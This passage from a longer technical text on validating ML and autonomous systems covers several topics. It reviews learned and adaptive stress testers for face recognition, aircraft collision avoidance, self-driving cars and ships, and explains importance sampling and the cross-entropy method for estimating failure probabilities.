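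The comparison also treats one iteration as one case, but each iteration renders K pairs of pictures, and Ruiz and colleagues do not give K. Their calculation holds if K = 1, but if K = 4, the searches could have rendered about 50,000 pairs, and the failure rate per pair would be roughly the same as in uniform random testing.

Gaussian random testing found seven failures in 1,000 cases on that same network, a higher rate than the learned tester's even if K was 1. The gap is wider on SE-CBAM-ResNet50. Of the 100 learned searches, 34 found no failure and must each have run for the full 200 iterations, so the 100 searches took at least 6,800 iterations in total. The other 66 each found a failure, which is less than 1 per 100 iterations, while Gaussian random testing found 2.3 per 100 cases. The learned tester might have found failures at a higher rate only on MobileNet, where the random rate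 is based on just two failures.

The Gaussian results call for some caution because the distribution's standard deviation was half the allowed range. About a third of its values for each parameter would fall outside the limits unless the researchers corrected them. If they did not, some failures may have come from faces more extreme than the other methods could produce. The learned tester's Gaussian has no built-in limits either, and the published description does not fully explain how the researchers enforced the limits.

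The clearest result in favour of the learned tester is that it succeeded in 42 to 66 searches out of 100, compared with 4 to 27 for random optimization. This suggests that averaging information from earlier cases helped the tester get past faces where small random steps made no progress. But the result doesn't show that an engineer with a fixed budget should prefer learned testing to drawing faces at random from a wide distribution.

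### From one failure to a region

A single failed face could be a fluke, because the network might recognize the person again if the nose were slightly longer or the cheek darker. A failure matters more if similar faces fail too, since one of them is then more likely to appear when the network is in use. Ruiz and colleagues suspected that most failures belong to connected regions, so they wrote an algorithm to trace them.

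The algorithm works like the paint bucket in a drawing program. It lays a grid over the simulator parameters around a known failure and tests the nearest point in each direction, which gives 2n neighbours for n parameters. Whenever a neighbour fails, the algorithm adds it to the failure region and adds that point's untested neighbours to a list of points to test. Points that pass form the edge of the region, and the algorithm stops when the list is empty.

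The researchers tried this with the first shape parameter and the first texture parameter. They compared a front view with a neutral expression to a profile view with an open jaw. Of the four networks, only ArcFace CBAM-ResNet50 had a failure region. The other three had no failures anywhere on the grid, so they provide no evidence on whether failures cluster. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore one region in one network, in a space with two of the simulator's many parameters.

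The flood-fill algorithm is hardly necessary in two dimensions. Ruiz and colleagues also tested the whole grid, which showed every failure, including any not connected to the first. The algorithm would save far more work in higher dimensions, but the regions there can become too large to trace. A region ten grid points wide in each of 62 dimensions would contain 10⁶² points. Engineers would have to vary a few parameters at a time, or test a random sample of nearby faces to estimate how many fail.

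Ranking networks by a test that varies only two simulator parameters can also be misleading. ArcFace MobileNet was the most robust network in the two-parameter test, staying well above the threshold everywhere. When the tester could change 62 parameters, it found a failure for the same network in 42 of 100 searches. All four networks were trained on the same photographs, so the differences between them come from their designs and training methods.

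The more recent *Where World Models Break* (2026) makes persistence part of the definition of a failure. It tests world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to a series of actions. The method searches for valid starting states or opening actions that lead to wrong predictions, and counts a wrong prediction only if it is reproducible and persists under small changes. This excludes flukes from the start, whereas Ruiz and colleagues looked for the neighbours after finding a failure.

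### What the found faces suggest

The faces that the networks failed on often had long noses or tucked jaws, which Ruiz and colleagues describe as ambiguous between front and side views. Others had very pale or very dark skin, or were asymmetrical. These features suggest possible causes, but the search changed dozens of parameters at once, so its results do not show which feature caused a failure.

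The results also do not establish that the same people would be misidentified in photographs. Ruiz and colleagues' condition for this is that a simulated case and its real counterpart should very probably have similar losses. The planted-weakness experiment supports this condition for head angle, but Ruiz and colleagues describe no comparison with photographs for the faces that the learned tester found.

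Later studies have used synthetic faces to isolate causes more carefully. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* describes a 2025 experiment that started with 50,000 faces from StyleGAN3, a network that generates photorealistic faces. The researchers drew a sample balanced by race and gender, degraded the images step by step, and ran them against a database, measuring both missed matches and false matches. This shows how each group's error rates change as image quality falls. The experiment doesn't search for the worst case, but its error rates are much easier to interpret than the 36%.

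*GANDiff FR* (2025) describes a similar audit with 10,000 synthetic faces in which lighting, pose and expression vary independently. Lighting accounted for about 42% of the remaining differences between demographic groups. The researchers also report a correlation above 0.85 between synthetic and real results. This is encouraging for comparisons between groups or networks, but the synthetic error rates could still be far too high or too low, and the correlation does not confirm that a failure on any particular synthetic face would also occur on a real one.

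### Face recognition since 2021

Ruiz and colleagues tested small research networks from 2021, so their results do not show the error rates of current products. Even before their paper appeared, the best commercial algorithms made few mistakes on controlled photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, the leading algorithms in August 2020 missed 0.25% to 0.35% of matching pairs, at thresholds strict enough to accept only one stranger in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for mugshots. The article also quotes a technology company's co-founder as saying that accuracy dropped on photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

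In a 2021 study of airport boarding, NIST found that the seven best of 29 algorithms identified at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt, with one stored photograph per passenger. The algorithms searched a database for each passenger, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the verification rates.

Accuracy has continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor reporting on its own product, says its latest entry in NIST's identification test made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The same evaluation included searches through a gallery of 12 million people. The improvement is relative, so it does not give the absolute error rate, and NIST's test conditions may not include the combinations a tester would look for.

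NIST's verification test now also has a category for heads turned by 45 degrees or more. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one company's algorithm ranked 181st in this category in January 2026 and 131st on photographs from border kiosks. Ruiz and colleagues deliberately built a weakness to head angle into their networks, and developers can now have NIST test for that weakness on real faces.

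### Testers for newer image models

Researchers have since applied learned testing to models that do much more than compare faces. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a tester trained by reinforcement learning to cause failures in models that handle both images and text. Its failure discovery rate was 47.6%, or 50.7% with an extra stage of training on examples, compared with 39.9% for ConMe, the strongest method without reinforcement learning. This advantage of 8 to 11 percentage points is much smaller than a fall from 99% to 36%, but it is more informative because the methods were scored on the same measure.

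The researchers also checked whether the tester was exploiting a single weakness repeatedly. The tester covered 126 different skills, with an average failure rate of 48.3% per skill. Ruiz and colleagues did no equivalent check, so it is unclear how many different weaknesses their 51 successful searches on one network found.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators themselves, searching for the smallest set of concepts that makes a text-to-image model fail. For example, if a model cannot draw a green bicycle on a beach, the search tries simpler requests to find out whether the problem is the bicycle, the colour or the combination. It found over 247,000 groups of failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, but that number depends partly on how finely the method divides them, so it can't be used as an error rate. Chen and colleagues also linked the failures to concepts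 that were scarce in the training data, the relationship Ruiz and colleagues created on purpose by removing faces turned to one side.

Image generators can also serve as simulators. The tester changes the generator's latent code, a list of numbers from which it produces an image, instead of parameters for noses and jaws. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) starts from an image of one class and moves its code towards that of an example from another class, producing one test image for each pair. This avoids the repeated search used by an earlier method, Mimicry, which refines each image while balancing several goals, but the paper evaluates the new method only on image classification.

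A tester that alters latent codes at random can drift away from the images that the generator was built to produce. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) explains why. The generator expects each number in the code to have a variance of 1. If the tester adds independent noise with variance δ at every step, the variance after k steps is

1 + kδ

With δ = 0.05, it doubles after 20 steps. The generator may then produce distorted pictures, and a network's mistakes on them would reveal little about how it performs on ordinary ones. FLAME's parameter limits reduce one form of this problem but don't remove it, as the face at the limit on every parameter shows.

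Generated faces look much more realistic than FLAME's, and *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* describes how generators such as StyleGAN give fine control over pose, expression and lighting. The review also notes that networks trained only on synthetic faces may generalize poorly to photographs because of subtle differences in texture, lighting and rendering.

Better-looking pictures do not necessarily close this gap. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), researchers trained the same type of network on images from each of 13 generators and tested it on real photographs. It scored between 9.9% and 45.5%, compared with 73.0% when trained on real photographs. The best result came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the older generators, and the worst from Qwen, a newer one. The experiment concerns training, so it does not directly measure how well generated images work as tests. But the network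 trained on Qwen's images scored 97.9% on other Qwen images, so a network can do very well on one generator's pictures and still fail on most real photographs.

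## Stress testing systems that act over time

A test of a face recognition network ends after one answer, but a collision avoidance system acts for a minute or more, and each decision changes the situation it faces next. Testers therefore look for a sequence of disturbances, each of which might be harmless alone. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing for large aircraft.

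### A reward for likely failures

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making a sequence of decisions. Such a process has states, actions, rewards, and a rule for getting from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In a stress test, the tester makes the decisions and the model under test is part of the environment. The state therefore includes both the model and its surroundings, for example the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The action is a disturbance, and the simulator computes the next state.

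Write xₜ for the disturbance at time step t, sₜ for the state at that step, and p(xₜ | sₜ) for the probability of that disturbance in that state. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a whole run is

P = p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

The tester looks for the highest P among all the runs that end in failure. Its reward has three parts:

- a bonus, R_E, if the run ends in a failure
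- a penalty, −d, if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for every disturbance along the way

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every disturbance has a cost, and rare ones cost more. Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but the probability of a run is a product. The logarithm turns one into the other:

log P = log p(x₀ | s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(x_T | s_T)

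Since the logarithm always increases with its argument, the failure with the largest sum is also the one with the largest product.

This invented example has three runs of a car approaching a pedestrian. The bonus is 10 and the miss distance is in metres.

| Run | Probability of each disturbance | Product | Sum of logs | End of run | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian suddenly leaps into the road | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | 0.00025 | −8.3 | Collision: +10 | 1.7 |
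| Pedestrian drifts towards the car | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | Collision: +10 | 3.1 |
| Pedestrian walks normally | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.1 | Misses by 3 m: −3 | −5.1 |

The drift gets the highest reward because it is four times as probable as the leap. Without the bonus, the safe run would have scored highest, at −5.1, compared with −6.9 for the drift and −8.3 for the leap. The bonus therefore has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run, so that probability only affects the ranking among failures. The bonus does not depend on severity, so a graze gets the same bonus as a head-on crash.

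The miss distance helps the tester only until it finds its first failure. Lee and colleagues note that engineers without such a measure can use a large fixed penalty instead, but the search then takes longer.

### Tree search over random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden internal state that carried over from one step to the next, so Lee and colleagues controlled the simulator only through its random seeds.

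A random number generator given the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the tester supplies a new seed to the simulator at each step, the list of seeds determines the entire run. The tester can then identify a hidden state by the list of seeds that leads to it, such as 412, 87, 9003. To return to that state, it resets the simulator and replays the list.

After each step, the simulator returns just three things: how probable the disturbance was, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. The tester never learns whether a seed made a pilot turn left or climb. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, and builds a tree in which every branch is a seed. Each run has four stages:

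1. Starting from the root, follow seeds that have led to high rewards, and sometimes try a new one.
2. On reaching a list of seeds that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with randomly drawn seeds.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for each seed on the path.

In the first stage, the tester picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the tester has chosen the seed there, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for seeds with few trials, so one bad result does not rule a seed out for good.

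There are so many possible seeds that a tester could try a new one on every visit and never learn which were good. Lee and colleagues therefore let the tester add a seed at a point only while the number already tried there is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits to that point. With their settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds, each tried four times on average.

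Randomly drawn seeds produce disturbances at the frequencies set by the simulator's probability model. The tester can't create a disturbance that the model would never generate, but it can string together many unlikely ones. It also can't refine a disturbance gradually, because consecutive seeds such as 412 and 413 may produce completely different manoeuvres, so it can only learn which opening sequences are worth continuing.

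The best run often comes from the random third stage, so the program keeps a separate record of the highest reward so far. It outputs a list of seeds that engineers can use to replay the failure as often as they like.

### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

The FAA developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system in use at the time. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Equipped aircraft also exchange messages so that two aircraft at risk of colliding do not both climb or both descend.

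A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues measured miss distance in a straight line at the closest point, which is an imperfect guide to whether a failure occurred. Two aircraft 400 feet apart at the same height count as a failure, but one aircraft passing 150 feet directly above another does not, even though those two are closer together.

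For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. The tester then influenced the pilots' speed, turns and climbs. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the simulated pilot followed it perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The sensors had no noise. Each search consisted of 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps, with one step per second.

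Of 100 such searches, 18 found a near mid-air collision. Of another 100 searches with three aircraft, 25 did. The second set used only 1,000 runs per search and a different starting arrangement, with the aircraft evenly spaced around a circle and heading for its centre. Because of these differences, the two rates don't show how much harder three aircraft are for ACAS X to handle. The searches that found nothing prove little, because a failure may not have been possible from every starting position.

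Many of the failures with two aircraft depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilot responded. The pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the instruction to reverse came too late. In other runs, pilots first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft they were about to pass.

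The most useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinated them in pairs, using messages to help settle which aircraft in each pair would climb and which would descend. One aircraft can therefore receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while they pass above and below it. In this failure, all three received conflicting messages and an instruction to follow the same vertical rate. They flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation, and a near mid-air collision followed after 38 seconds. The aircraft had complied with the system, so developers could not blame the failure on reckless flying.

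The ACAS X developers already knew that coordination in pairs could cause this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search found this real defect without being directed towards it.

Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each failure, such as 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the coordination failure and 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing. A pilot's rate of turn can take any value in a range, so each exact value has probability zero, and a density describes how concentrated the probability is around that value. A density depends on the units used and is not the probability of an accident. Densities can help rank similar encounters, but these two encounters had different numbers of aircraft and different starting models, so even the ratio of their densities has no clear meaning.

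The ranking also depends on how accurate the pilot model is. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it gives them any instruction, and a warned pilot is less likely to swerve into another aircraft. The simulator left these warnings out, so Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implied. Developers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent such failures, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

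Lee and colleagues also compared the tester with random simulation on 100 encounters between two aircraft. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, since tree search does extra calculations between runs. The tester found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none at any of the time limits. This is stronger evidence for a learned tester than the face recognition comparison, because both methods had the same computing time and the same measure of success. However, the rule of three cannot turn random simulation's zero into a bound on the failure probability, because the limits were set in computing time rather than number of runs.

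The team gave the ACAS X developers its findings, which it says contributed to the certification case. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

### Why 18% is not an accident rate

Like the 36% for face recognition, the 18% depends on the tester's budget, because it is a percentage of searches, each made up of 2,000 runs. The searches also started from positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and most flights never come near such positions.

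An estimate of risk needs cases drawn at random from a model of real encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such simulations for a later version of ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | TCAS: near mid-air collisions per encounter | ACAS X: near mid-air collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% |
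| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% |

LLCEM is the radar-based model that also supplied the starting positions for the two-aircraft searches. The rate for ACAS X on LLCEM is about a thousandth of the 18% find rate. With the same software, the rate on SA01 is over 100 times higher than on LLCEM, so even an estimate from properly random sampling means little without a description of the encounters. All three rates are per encounter, and converting them to rates per flight would also require knowing how often flights run into such encounters.

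The LLCEM rate does not apply directly to the searches either. If each random run had a 0.0174% chance of failing, 2,000 runs would have a 29% chance of including at least one failure, higher than the tester's 18%. Yet random simulation found no failures in the timed comparison. Perhaps it completed too few runs, or failures were possible from only a few of the 100 starting positions. The searches also assumed perfect sensors and obedient pilots, which may have made failures rarer.

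### Unavoidable failures and repeats

Rewarding a tester for every collision also rewards it for collisions that no model could have prevented. Once the tester has found one kind of failure that earns the reward, it has little incentive to look for others. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated both problems on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

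The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance. At every step, the tester chose the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. With the usual reward, the most common result was a collision in which the car was not at fault. In one run, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side.

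The remedy was to make fault part of the definition of failure. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that say when a situation is dangerous and what each road user must then do. For a car driving towards a stationary obstacle, RSS gives a minimum safe distance of

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the braking it must then apply. If the situation becomes dangerous and the car does not respond as the rules require, its behaviour at that step is improper. The tester received credit for a collision only if the share of improper steps exceeded a set threshold. For all other runs, that share replaced miss distance as the guide to how close the run came to counting as a failure.

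Corso and colleagues trained a tester with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each tester. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the steps. Engineers can learn from failures like one in which measurement errors caused the car to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

The new definition of failure guaranteed part of this result, since blameless collisions no longer counted. The experiment also showed that the tester could still find collisions under the stricter definition. Corso and colleagues assumed an RSS response time of zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. At 40 km/h, with their figures for acceleration and braking, this gives a safe distance of 9 metres. A response time of half a second would raise it to about 15.5 metres, so some behaviour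 that had counted as proper would become improper. RSS also applies to the car's behaviour only once danger is imminent, so it may miss an earlier mistake, such as approaching a crowded crossing too fast.

The second experiment addressed repeated failures of the same kind. It had two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian on each side of the road. Coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car counted as a failure. The tester had to return its 25 best failures. With the usual reward, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it in all 25.

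Corso and colleagues then added a bonus for failures that looked different from those already found. They divided each path into the same number of segments, took the centre of each segment, and averaged the distances between corresponding centres. The bonus increased with the average distance from earlier failures. They kept the number of search iterations the same.

| Kind of failure | Usual reward | With the bonus for difference |
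|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The tester now found two kinds of failure that point to weaknesses in the driving rules, though the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25. The fault-based reward might have removed those, but Corso and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and left combining them for later work. The bonus may also rank an unusual failure above a more probable one, so the tester's best result is no longer necessarily the most likely failure.

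### Variety across the whole space

The bonus for difference compares the paths that vehicles take, but it doesn't show which starting conditions the tester has missed. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tracks both paths and starting conditions. Its tester divides the range of each simulator parameter into intervals, which splits the parameter space into boxes, and records the number of tests in each box and the share that failed.

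The tester then alternates between two ways of choosing cases. While recent tests produce enough failures, it makes small changes to earlier cases, preferring cases where a small change has a large effect. When the failure rate falls below a threshold, it moves to untested boxes. With probability α, it picks one next to a box with many failures, and otherwise it picks any untested box. It also saves cases in which the model behaved unusually, as starting points for later tests.

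Chu and colleagues tried DiCriTest on five systems: a neural network for collision avoidance in drones, a group of cooperating agents, a simulated walking robot and two driving programs in the CARLA simulator. On average, it found 56% more failures than MDPFuzz, an earlier tester. Much of that average comes from one of the driving programs, where the gain was 183%. On the other four systems, it was between 20% and 31%. DiCriTest also found 37% to 172% more failures than random testing on the three systems that allowed the comparison.

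Its advantage in variety is less clear. The drone experiment used 100,000 tests per method. The failure counts for random testing and MDPFuzz in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tester | Failures found | Boxes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | about 358 | 303 |
| MDPFuzz | about 799 | 98 |
| DiCriTest | 973 | 135 |

Chu and colleagues say the last column measures how widely the failures were spread, although their formula counts every tested box. If the column counts only boxes with failures, almost every failure that random testing found was in a new box, while DiCriTest found about seven failures per box. Random testing also covered more boxes with the cooperating agents, 783 against 645, and fewer only with the walking robot, 110 against 151. An engineer who wants to know where a model fails may therefore learn more from the 358 failures found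 by random testing than from the 973 found by DiCriTest.

The results also depend on α. Chu and colleagues tried six values in the drone experiment and chose 0.8, which gave the 973 failures. Four of the other values gave between 585 and 752, fewer than MDPFuzz found. They say a high α should concentrate the search and reduce variety, but coverage was lowest with α = 0 (98 boxes) and highest with α = 1 (150 boxes). Another measure compares the model's behaviour across failures, but it provides little evidence because the improvements given in the text do not match the values in the table.

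### Implausible behaviour

Even a varied set of failures is of little use if other road users leave the model no time to react. *Dynasto*, which combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over starting conditions, has explicit rules for discarding collisions caused this way. Its tester drives one car on a simulated two-lane highway and tries to make the model under test crash into it.

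After each collision, a program checks the recording against three rules in temporal logic. A collision is invalid if the tester's car cut in without leaving a safe distance, braked in front of the model's car at less than a safe distance, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. The tester earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one, in proportion to how far it fell short of the safe distance when it started the manoeuvre.

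For two cars in the same lane, with the published settings, the safe distance in metres is

d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car, both in metres per second. If the car behind is travelling at 30 metres per second and the one in front at 20, the safe distance is 61 metres. But if both are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, it is only 10 metres, which the car behind covers in 0.4 seconds. The formula assumes that an automated car reacts within 0.2 seconds and can brake as hard as the car in front. For a slower system, some of the "valid" failures would be unavoidable.

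The rules can also discard collisions that should count. As written, the third rule rejects a collision if the tester's car accelerated behind the model's car at any time in the run, even if the crash came later and had another cause.

Dynasto reportedly found 60% to 70% more valid failures than a tester that used reinforcement learning alone. The gain may come mainly from the added search over starting conditions rather than from the validity rules. To measure the effect of the rules, a study could run testers with and without them and compare the share of collisions that were valid.

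Dynasto also groups similar failures after the search. It turns each recording into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and links recordings with similar sequences. This reduced about 200 distinct failures per driving system to about 12 patterns, few enough for engineers to examine one by one.

### The same tester, trained five times

Learned testers start from random settings and learn from random trials, so two training runs of the same tester can produce different results. Few studies measure how much the results vary. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained each of three testers five times to cause collisions with a simulated ship.

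When the ship's software found a vessel on a collision course, it slowed the ship and turned it to starboard. It could respond to only one vessel at a time, which was a known weakness. The tester steered two other vessels by giving each up to five new waypoints between its start and its destination. The tester could choose a new waypoint only when the vessel reached the previous one, and only within 30 degrees of the vessel's course. These limits prevented the constant swerving towards the ship that had made the results of earlier testers unrealistic.

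The reward also differed from that of Lee and colleagues by replacing the log-probability of each disturbance with a penalty for sharp changes of course, based on an assumed bell curve. The resulting routes are smooth but not necessarily common at sea.

As with ACAS X, the tester could not observe the simulator's full state. The simulator linked separate models of the engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts. Tree search handles hidden states by replaying seeds, but it must restart for each new encounter. Sitorus and colleagues wanted a tester they could train once and reuse in different traffic. They gave one version a neural network with a memory of earlier observations and compared it with two versions without memory.

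All three used standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much the tester can change in one update, and recurrent PPO adds the memory. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and rewards the tester for keeping its choices varied. The score is the percentage of 100 traffic situations in which the tester caused a collision with the ship.

| Algorithm | Scores in five training runs (%) | Mean score | Mean training time |
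|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 68, 64, 65, 68, 69 | 66.8% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 58, 68, 66, 63, 71 | 65.2% | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 54, 57, 51, 43, 54 | 51.8% | 7.1 days |

Recurrent PPO beat ordinary PPO by ten points in the first run, but over five runs the gap shrank to 1.6 points. That is well within the variation between runs, and ordinary PPO was ahead in three of the five. The experiment therefore doesn't show that memory helps the tester find more collisions. Recurrent PPO's scores varied less, but five runs are too few to rule out luck. The gap between SAC and the other two is much larger than the variation and probably real.

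A tester with a lower average can still find a collision that the others miss. In one traffic situation, the ship was much faster than the other vessels, and only SAC found a collision in the runs that Sitorus and colleagues compared. It sent a vessel far off its original course and then turned it sharply into the ship's path. In two other situations, no tester found a collision, apparently because the vessels could not reach the ship in time. A search may therefore find nothing because of the choice of algorithm or the geometry of the encounter, even if the ship's software is unsafe.

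Each run used 64 processor cores, and most took more than five days. Together, the 15 runs used roughly 142,000 core-hours. Sitorus and colleagues report no results for random testing, so it is unknown how many of the collisions would have turned up without training. They also scored the testers on the same 100 traffic situations they had trained them on, so it is unclear how well a tester would do in new traffic.

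They did try new software, in which the ship responded by turning to port instead of starboard. They ran the recurrent PPO tester from the first training run against it without further training, and its score fell from 68% to 19%. This drop alone does not show that the new version was safer.

Sitorus and colleagues then trained the tester for another 10 million steps, as many as the first time, with one of the two versions chosen at random for each simulated voyage. After this training, the tester caused collisions in 55% of situations with either version. Most of the earlier drop to 19% had occurred because the tester had learned to exploit a ship that turns to starboard. A developer who changes a model and reruns an old tester can therefore conclude that the model has improved when the tester is just outdated, and ruling that out may take about as much training as the original test.

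## Estimating how often a system fails

An engineer can't tell from 500 failures found in testing whether the model fails once in a hundred cases or once in a million, because the count also depends on how many cases the tester ran. To turn the count into a failure probability, the engineer needs to know how much more often the tester tried each case than the case occurs in operation. Importance sampling uses that ratio to correct the count. It works only if the tester draws cases at random with known probabilities, so engineers can't simply apply it to failures found by an evolutionary search.

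### Reweighting the cases

In the earlier example of the self-driving car, the true failure probability was 0.000388, but two collisions in 60 test drives, 20 each in clear weather, rain and fog, gave a raw rate of 3.3%. Suppose both collisions happened in fog. A third of the test drives were in fog, compared with one in 1,000 real drives, so each fog collision should count as only 0.001 / (1/3) = 0.003 of a collision:

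(0.003 + 0.003) / 60 = 0.0001

This happens to equal fog's contribution to the true failure probability. The rest is missing because the 40 drives in clear weather and rain had only a 4% chance of including a collision.

In general, let P(s) again be the probability of case s in operation, q(s) the probability that the tester draws it, and f(s) the chance that it ends in failure. The failure probability is

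p = the sum of P(s) f(s) = the sum of q(s) × [P(s)/q(s)] × f(s)

The second sum is an average over cases drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n cases from q, give each the weight w = P/q, and compute

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of w over the cases that failed

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly p, as long as q(s) is above zero for every case that can both occur and fail. The choice of q then affects only how widely the estimates scatter:

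variance = (1/n) × [ the sum of P(s)² f(s) / q(s) − p² ]

Statisticians call the sum in the brackets the second moment. Under random testing, q equals P, so the second moment is p. The table compares three ways of choosing the weather. Its last column gives the number of drives needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of p.

| Mix | Clear | Rain | Fog | Second moment | Drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
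| Random testing | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.00039 | 258,000 |
| Mostly fog | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.00047 | 313,000 |
| Best mix | 0.655 | 0.322 | 0.023 | 0.00019 | 125,000 |

The first row agrees with a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that random testing needs about 10^(r+2) samples to estimate a probability near 10^−r with 10% error.

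Spending half the drives on fog makes the estimate worse than random testing. Few clear-weather collisions turn up, and each has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so together they account for 86% of the second moment. Testing each condition in proportion to its share of all failures (23%, 51% and 26%) would be no better than random testing, because the second moment would again be exactly p. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best q is proportional to P(s) × √f(s).

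If every case either always fails or never does, the best q is the operating distribution restricted to the cases that fail. All the weights then equal p and the estimate has zero variance, but building this q requires already knowing p.

The best mix halves the number of drives at most, because the tester can choose only the weather. Suppose all the clear-weather collisions happen in low sun, which makes up 1% of clear drives. A tester that learned this and chose drives accordingly would need about 21,000 drives, a twelfth as many as random testing. Large savings depend on learning where the failures are within each kind of weather.

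Searching for the most likely failure can help in choosing q. According to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, approximate knowledge of the most likely failures may be enough, since random draws also cover nearby cases. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) at NASA Ames take a related approach in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, using a reinforcement learning tester to guide the sampling.

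When a tester chooses a disturbance at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences compound. If q makes every disturbance in a 50-step run slightly too rare, with a ratio of 1.1, the run's weight is 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.005. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also produce infinite variance.

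### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a suitable q in stages, using a score for how close each case came to failure. The engineer picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves with adjustable means, and starts from the operating distribution. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw cases from the current q and run them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of scores exceed, or use the failure threshold itself once at least 10% of the cases fail.
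3. Give each case above the threshold its weight, P/q.
4. Fit a new q to these weighted cases.

For a bell curve with a fixed width, the new mean is simply the weighted average of the selected cases:

new mean = (the sum of w × s) / (the sum of w)

Once the threshold reaches the level that counts as failure, the tester estimates p using fresh cases drawn from the final q, because reusing the cases that shaped q could bias the result. The cross-entropy method is named for its fitting step, which minimizes the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between q and the distribution of the selected cases.

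As an invented example, suppose a car leaves its lane when the crosswind exceeds 4, on a scale where wind in operation follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000. With large enough rounds, the method proceeds as follows:

| Round | Mean wind the tester draws | Threshold | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
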